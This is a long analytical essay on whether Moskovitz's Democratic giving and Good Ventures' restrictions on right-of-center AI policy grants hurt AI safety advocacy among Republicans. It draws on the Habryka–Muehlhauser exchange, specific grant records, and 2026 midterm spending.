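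Habryka also had little evidence here. He knew of one or two right-of-center projects that had found funding with some involvement from Open Philanthropy, which he thought had been slightly unhelpful. Muehlhauser guessed that his colleagues had simply not rated those projects highly, and said he counted being right-of-center in a proposal's favor.

He had a stronger reply to the prediction that grantees would lose their funding for talking to conservatives. He wrote that Good Ventures was directly funding plenty of work that engaged with the right, such as the Horizon fellows, some of whom worked for Republican senators. That is good evidence against a ban on contact with Republicans, but it doesn't show that Good Ventures would fund a conservative think tank, since Horizon is nonpartisan.

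### How much of the money was Good Ventures' money

The value of those other donors depends on how much they gave. Habryka said Good Ventures accounted for at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, "including specifically for my team".

Habryka offered a bet that the share for 2024 would exceed 90 percent, after discounting money that outside donors would have given anyway. The 95 percent was his median estimate for all of Open Philanthropy, including global health and animal welfare. He did not claim it for AI governance and policy, the part of the budget that mattered to the argument, where he had less information and could imagine the figure being "substantially lower".

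Muehlhauser did not want to spend more time on it but linked to an example of outside funding, a pooled fund. Habryka replied with an estimate that the fund received about $20 million a year from donors other than Good Ventures. He gave Open Philanthropy half the credit for raising that money, or $10 million a year. Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, so it would take roughly three such funds to reach 5 percent.

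Open Philanthropy directed about $100 million from other donors in 2024. Compared with $600 million from Good Ventures, that puts Good Ventures' share of the total at about 86 percent, and Habryka would lose the bet. If Open Philanthropy deserves only half the credit for the outside money, as he assumed for his example, the share rises to about 92 percent and he would win. Nobody has measured how much the outside money should be discounted.

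None of this is much evidence about funding for conservative AI groups, since most of the outside money went to global health. A conservative founder would want to know how much money was available from donors willing to fund that kind of group. Muehlhauser gave the only estimate in the exchange, "millions (maybe tens of millions)," and did not name the donors.

### Moskovitz's own comments

Muehlhauser did not explain why Good Ventures set its limit. The closest thing to a first-hand account is a set of comments Moskovitz wrote under the June 2024 announcement, five months before Muehlhauser confirmed the limit existed. Moskovitz has since deleted his account, so the forum shows his comments as anonymous, as it does some by other people. An archived copy of his profile preserves several of his comments under his name.

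In one of these comments, Moskovitz explained that grants took more from him than money. His example was "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work", which he called a "stressful side hustle" that year. The comment connects his Democratic donations to his philanthropy, but not in the way Habryka proposed. Moskovitz was worried that opponents would punish him for the donations, and he did not write that a conservative grantee would embarrass him in front of Democrats.

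In the archived profile, Moskovitz also said that he wanted "agency over our grants" and was tired of discovering he had paid to give a platform to somebody he personally loathed. The remark came out of a quarrel over community events and their speakers, in which he objected to the way rationalists, the community around LessWrong, made room for fringe opinions. It was not about conservatives in general and isn't evidence about policy groups.

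Another user had suggested that Good Ventures give money to an independent grantmaker and disclaim responsibility for the results. In a comment that is almost certainly his, Moskovitz wrote that he had once proposed the same thing, but his team told him it was naive because the world would hold him and Cari Tuna responsible anyway. He wrote that people in San Francisco largely reviled the couple for supporting Chesa Boudin, the progressive district attorney whom voters recalled in 2022. He said he had not even voted for Boudin, and that the only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that backed Boudin in later years. The comment is not on Moskovitz's archived profile, but Habryka's reply addressed the writer as someone who shared a reputation and a fortune with Tuna.

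In this case the embarrassment came from the left. Someone who learned from it might well avoid conservative advocacy groups, but would have much the same reason to avoid progressive ones.

One more comment, which another participant in the thread quoted as Moskovitz's while his account still existed, comes closer to Habryka's theory. In it, Moskovitz rejected "PR risk" as too narrow a description of his reasons and listed other things that were scarcer than capital: "energy, attention, stress, political influence." A major Democratic donor who wants to protect his political influence could have a motive for keeping away from the right. But Moskovitz did not say whose good opinion he had in mind, and none of these comments mentions AI policy groups, so party loyalty as the reason for the limit is still Habryka's inference.

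Party loyalty alone also doesn't explain the timing of Open Philanthropy's grants. Moskovitz had spent tens of millions of dollars against Trump by the end of 2020, yet in 2021, as a forum commenter pointed out, Open Philanthropy supported a criminal justice center at the American Conservative Union, which runs the CPAC conference. It had also made three immigration policy grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots.

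Habryka later gave an account that deals with this problem. In Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode from April 2025, he said Moskovitz became more concerned about reputation sometime between mid-2023 and early 2024. He claimed that from then on, a project had to be *obviously* safe for Good Ventures' reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with the foundation to argue for exceptions.

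That mechanism is plausible. If staff don't know exactly where the boundary is and can't easily ask, they will drop proposals that Good Ventures might have accepted, so a narrow limit could have wide effects. But the episode gives only Habryka's side, as Aceso Under Glass acknowledged. Open Philanthropy declined to take part and sent a written response.

Moskovitz accepted, based on what Habryka told him about Open Philanthropy's staff, that his decisions had had a chilling effect. He wrote that this "wasn't what I was aiming for" and that he would try to reduce it. He also argued that his apparent power came from the lack of other donors, and offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board.

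### The grants on record and the October 2025 change

The clearest test case is the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology think tank near the US Capitol that began in Silicon Valley as Lincoln Labs. Its supporters include conservative funders such as the Bradley Foundation, the Sarah Scaife Foundation and DonorsTrust, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. It received two grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, both for policy research and advocacy on AI safety:

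| Date | Amount | Type of grant |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $552,500 | Project support |
| July 2024 | $423,500 | "Exit grant", for operational support |

The amounts come from Good Ventures, including its record of the exit grant, *Foundation for American Innovation*. Open Philanthropy dates the earlier support to June 2023.

The two grants total $976,000 and disprove the literal version of Habryka's accusation, because they show that Good Ventures had funded a right-of-center AI policy group. One of the payments came a month after the withdrawal. Habryka either missed that payment when he searched the 2024 grants or searched before it was public. But funders normally make exit grants when they are leaving and want to give the recipient time to replace the money, so the second payment also fits his claim that Good Ventures was ending its support for such groups. Neither grant record gives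 a reason for the exit.

The sums were modest for the field. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists $11.5 million over two years for that think tank in April 2025, almost twelve times FAI's total. The institute may have had more staff or a stronger proposal, so the gap doesn't demonstrate bias.

FAI found other backers. Its list of supporters includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn funds AI safety work. This is consistent with Muehlhauser's point about other donors, but the list has no dates or amounts, so it's impossible to tell from it whether anyone replaced the lost money. The list also includes Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving, but since it covers past supporters, this may refer only to the two old grants.

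On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy wrote in an update under the original announcement that Good Ventures was now willing to consider "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy" case by case. Good Ventures would also fund work on digital minds again. Open Philanthropy hoped to share clearer criteria later. It did not consider these changes "a huge update" because it was already working with more outside donors.

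The word "wider" suggests that Good Ventures had already been open to some right-of-center proposals and closed to others, which is closer to Muehlhauser's description than to Habryka's. It also means that there had been a real restriction, though eleven months earlier Muehlhauser had told people not to worry much about it. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the change. By then Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, which made conservative advice on AI more valuable, but that is only a guess at the motive.

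Good Ventures has made no publicly known grant to a conservative AI policy group since the update. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because grants can take time to appear in the records and money from other donors may never appear there. Jason's request for disclosure is still only half met, because a conservative founder now knows that Good Ventures will consider a proposal, but not what would lead it to reject one.

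## Effects on AI safety work with Republicans

Moskovitz's politics could damage AI safety work with Republicans. Republican offices might distrust groups he funds, groups might avoid conservatives to protect their funding, and people who would have started conservative AI policy groups might decide not to. There is little public evidence for any of these effects. No Republican staffer appears to have said publicly that they turned a group away over Moskovitz's donations to Democrats, and no group appears to have said that it refused his money because of those donations.

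### Distrust in Republican offices

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a prominent conservative think tank, also took fellows. Good Ventures, the foundation Moskovitz co-founded, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The best evidence of distrust would be testimony from congressional staff, or a record of which groups Republican offices refused to meet and why, but neither is public.

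One host was Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While the fellow was there, his office worked with the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

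These placements are good evidence against a general Republican boycott. But an office may accept a free staff member more readily than a think tank's advice, and the count leaves out any office that turned one down. It also predates the much louder attacks of September 2026.

Even where there is distrust, Moskovitz's party may not be the cause. Neither the Washington Examiner's article on Horizon nor its article on the Tarbell Center, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, mentions his Democratic donations. Both present him as an effective altruist. Trump administration officials made a similar complaint in September, according to Scribner's (2026) *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", and the administration argued that it would make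 the United States fall behind China. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, acknowledged in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the effective altruism label has "a lot of baggage". A staffer who dislikes effective altruism would probably distrust a grantee even if Moskovitz had never donated to a candidate.

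Humans First provides the closest thing to testimony from a conservative group. It grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received Open Philanthropy money. Humans First began as a cross-party movement and relaunched in April 2026 as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who helped organize the January 6 rally in 2021. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called the group a front for effective altruists and Moskovitz a "leftist billionaire". The article also claimed that half the electorate is deeply suspicious of effective altruist institutions, but cited no poll.

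In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years. "We have not taken any money from him," she said. "I don't know who he is." She did not claim to have turned down an offer, but her denial does suggest that a conservative group needs to explain away a link to Moskovitz. The link did not stop more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, from signing the group's May 2026 letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release.

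### Grantees that might avoid conservatives

Habryka predicted that grantees would avoid the right. Nobody has published an internal email, a former employee's account or an example of a grant lost after a conservative event that would support this prediction.

The public behavior of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the Action Fund's grantees, suggests by contrast that it is not afraid of offending Democratic donors. In Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, the group's communications chief praised Republican senator Josh Hawley for opposing a ban on state AI laws. In 2026 the group ran advertisements against Democratic representative Lori Trahan over a draft AI bill she had written with Republican Jay Obernolte. However, it is unclear how much the group depends on the Action Fund's money, so it may have had little to lose.

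The Bull Moose Project complains that the network has too much contact with the right. According to the Examiner, it reported that the network hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that grantees avoid Republicans altogether, although an organization can hire a Republican lobbyist and still know little about what conservatives think. Quiet avoidance is also hard to detect, because a group that decides not to attend a conservative conference leaves no record of the decision.

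### Conservative groups that nobody founded

This is the most plausible of the three kinds of harm, because Open Philanthropy confirmed that its main donor had restricted this type of grant. The most useful evidence would be testimony from someone who abandoned plans for a conservative AI policy group because Good Ventures would not fund it, but no such person has come forward.

There was probably an audience for such groups before much money arrived. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, a November 2024 essay, describes conversations in which national security and technological supremacy "consistently resonated" with conservatives. It calls for many more organizations to do similar work. The essay describes its authors' own outreach, so it is weak evidence of how conservatives in general would have responded.

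Some groups did appear, including the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for caution about AI and is led by the conservative campaign strategist Brendan Steinhauser. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans (Baeza Garcia 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That is about fifteen times what Good Ventures gave the Foundation for American Innovation. The project supports Muehlhauser's claim that other donors would pay for this work, but the money came 18 months into Trump's second term, and earlier funding might have helped build relationships that are harder to build now.

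In *The Flood*, an essay on AI safety's political money, Leicht still sees a thin field, with only "a handful of advocacy organisations" in Washington, most of them committed to the same strategy. He attributes this to donors funding the few groups that already had experienced political staff, which then found it easier to raise more. He does not blame Moskovitz, and his explanation would hold for any large early donor.

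### The Foundation for American Innovation in the Daily Signal

The Daily Signal's May 2026 article shows how a conservative group can become associated with its donor's politics. The article's main target was Anthropic, which had asked three outside groups for feedback on how its model Claude handles elections. Lucas looked into the groups' funding. One of the groups was the Foundation for American Innovation, a member of the State Policy Network, a coalition of more than 200 conservative and libertarian think tanks. Lucas reported that the foundation had received $976,000 from Coefficient Giving, then brought up Moskovitz's donations in support of Kamala Harris.

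Those donations have no obvious bearing on the think tank's advice about Claude, and Lucas did not identify any position the think tank had changed. He was, to some extent, judging a conservative organization by its donor, but Moskovitz was one of several donors he treated this way. He also listed the Packard Foundation, whose $1.7 million grant in 2024 was larger than Good Ventures' two grants combined, and the Hewlett Foundation, which he linked to Planned Parenthood. He would probably have written a similar paragraph about the think tank if it had taken money from a different left-of-center funder.

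Lucas also gave readers reasons to trust the group. Its conservative backers, the Bradley and Sarah Scaife foundations, each gave more than $300,000 a year in 2023 and 2024, so their support continued after Good Ventures made its first grant in June 2023. The article does not mention any Republican office or conservative donor that broke with the think tank over Good Ventures' funding.

Zach Graves, its president, told Lucas that no funder provides more than 10 percent of its revenue and that its work influences its funders' thinking, rather than the reverse. The first claim is the better defense, because it means the group could withstand the loss of any one donor. A new conservative organization that got half its budget from Good Ventures could not make that defense. The example is therefore much more reassuring about established think tanks with many donors than about the small groups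 that most need a first grant.

### Republican support for AI safeguards

Many Republicans have backed limits on AI despite the attacks on the groups that promote them. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors wrote to congressional leaders, as Republicans, to oppose it. Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled in the Senate, which removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The final margin overstates the opposition. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, told Woolf that by then everyone had realized "the votes weren't there", so supporters had little reason to hold out. (Woolf's article appeared in Transformer, whose main donor is Coefficient Giving, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.)

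Republican-led states have also acted on AI. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, opposed the moratorium because it would have undone a new state law protecting children from AI harms. If the Bull Moose Project is right that the donor network was behind AI bills in several Republican-led states, the donors' politics did not keep legislators there from considering its proposals. When the idea of a moratorium returned in November 2025, Republicans were openly split, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

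In September 2026, ten House members asked their leaders to take up legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency "immediately". The signers were seven Democrats and three Republicans (Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick), according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" that same week. Obernolte had earlier dismissed the idea of "an army of evil robots" taking over, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. He evidently wanted safeguards without sharing effective altruists' view of extinction.

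Fewer Republicans support the most demanding proposals. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies, had only one Republican backer in early December 2026, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet".

Polling by party is the weakest part of this evidence. Beall told Woolf that Republicans and Democrats were both "70th-percentile 'not excited' about AI", which apparently means about 70 percent of each, but he did not name a poll. People who are not excited about AI also do not necessarily want it regulated. In an NBC exit poll from the 2026 midterms, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but that figure does not separate Republicans from Democrats or AI from data centers.

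This support does not rule out harm from the funding, because nobody can observe how much support there would have been under a different main donor. Suppose distrust of a bill's advocates reduced the number of Republican offices backing it from 20 to 12. Reporters would still describe the bill as bipartisan, and the eight missing offices would not appear in any count.

Much of the Republican support also came from people who did not need a think tank to persuade them. Paxton was a teacher and school counselor, the governors wanted to keep their states' powers, and some evangelicals object to AI on religious grounds. Distrust of expert groups would matter more for technical rules on advanced models, which fewer Republicans support. But Trump's position, industry lobbying and a general dislike of regulation could each explain that too, so the weaker support doesn't prove that Moskovitz did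 damage.

### Whether partisan money hurts a popular cause

Leicht expects each party to need its own advocates and donors, and thinks that money flowing through a few visible channels gives opponents an easy target. His worry differs slightly from that of some people in AI safety, who want funders to avoid partisan groups for fear of alienating the other side. A presidential candidate on the unconventional right might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, Leicht writes, "but not if that donor had their roots in the Democratic establishment." He gives no example of a candidate who refused, but Moskovitz fits his description of the donor well. Leicht recommends more organizations with different politics, including some that disagree about policy.

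A LessWrong post by garrison (2026), *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that partisan support does not damage a cause that is already popular. Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal occupation of Minneapolis under heavy partisan criticism because the policies were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed with him. Garrison concludes that AI safety needs the largest audiences it can get, many of which are partisan. Garrison also favors funding right-wing groups.

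Events in autumn 2026 offer some support for this. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that, a month after Trump's "hoax" post, a new body called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks, including the control of models. The body gave the job of setting up incident reporting to Emil Michael, the official who had called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian. Hostility to the movement did not prevent a step that many of its members wanted. Public pressure or recent security incidents may have been the reason.

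Garrison's examples are less useful for understanding the everyday work of a policy group. Voters had opinions about tariffs and the border, but few have one about how a company should test a model for dangerous capabilities, so a congressional office has to rely on advisers, and its trust in them matters more. A particular grantee can lose access because of a partisan donor even if its cause is popular enough to keep its support.

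Garrison also claims that groups rarely turn down donors for funding the other side, just as companies routinely give to both parties. The possible exception is a donor very well known as a partisan, like George Soros on the left or Charles Koch on the right. Moskovitz could qualify based on how much he has given to Democrats.

Moskovitz is much less famous than Soros, though. Kremer claimed not to know who he was, and although she had an obvious reason to distance herself from him, the same claim about Soros would have been absurd. Scribner's explanation of the administration's attacks mentions Sam Bankman-Fried and Open Philanthropy but not Moskovitz. The Examiner and the Daily Signal both introduced him to their conservative readers as a co-founder of Facebook or its parent, Meta. The Foundation for American Innovation accepted two grants when he was already a major Democratic donor.

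Moskovitz does not fit the exception among the general public. He may be getting closer to it among the much smaller group of people who work on AI in Republican politics, because Sacks, the Bull Moose Project and The Dossier have all publicized his role. That group matters more to a grantee than the public does. Garrison's test also covers only whether organizations accept the money, and an organization can accept it and then find that fewer people will meet with it.

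### The newer money

Donors to the 2026 midterms were more willing to support both parties. AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races by mid-October (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Donors told Curi that party was not their main motive and that they feared industry money would silence candidates. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, gave to candidates of both parties who seemed open to taking AI risks seriously.

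*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the Higher Ground Institute's post-election guide, puts independent spending by super PACs at $44.4 million on the safety side and $27.9 million on the industry side. These totals cover only that type of spending, so they are not directly comparable with Curi's. The $44.4 million also combines two quite different strategies.

The Public First network, whose parent nonprofit had received $40 million from Anthropic by then, supported candidates in both parties. Gage names nine of them. All four Democrats won, but only one of the five Republicans did, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year, so the results are weak evidence of whether AI safety is a losing issue for Republicans. But the network will have fewer Republican allies in the new Congress than it tried to elect.

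Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, set out to punish candidates they saw as too close to the AI industry. Gage credits them with defeating all 11 of their targets, but this counts the Ohio Republican Jon Husted twice because he is on both lists. The ten people targeted were nine Republicans and one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California. A veteran of Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. Guardrails' director told Curi that AI was "a very important place for Democrats to be stepping into", but some Democrats complained that opposing Democratic candidates could help elect Republicans.

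Gage calls these groups "AI Populists" and separates them from the AI safety movement, but the campaign finance tracker she uses labels both "pro-safety". Republican offices may not distinguish between the two either. If they don't, the 2026 campaign gave those offices a new reason, independent of Moskovitz, to see AI safety as a Democratic cause.

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown has moved toward the Republicans. According to *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026), his few earlier donations, including $35 to Sanders in 2016 and $2,900 to a congressional candidate in 2022, all went to Democratic candidates. In 2026 he gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he also gave $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor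 of Tennessee and apparently $25,000 to a group that recruits Republican candidates in Texas. Blackburn had co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium on state AI laws.

Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, started giving to Republicans in April, weeks after Anthropic sued the Pentagon for labeling it a supply-chain risk. Shultz sees a "conveniently timed rebrand", and the timing fits a company trying to repair its relations with the administration. Brown also reportedly served as Anthropic's go-between with the White House, and by October Trump was saying he liked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If Brown gave for access, he at least thought that a donor's party mattered to Republicans, which is the assumption behind the worry about Moskovitz. Brown's three gifts total about $280,000, or roughly 0.2 percent of what the Bull Moose Project says Moskovitz has given to Democrats.
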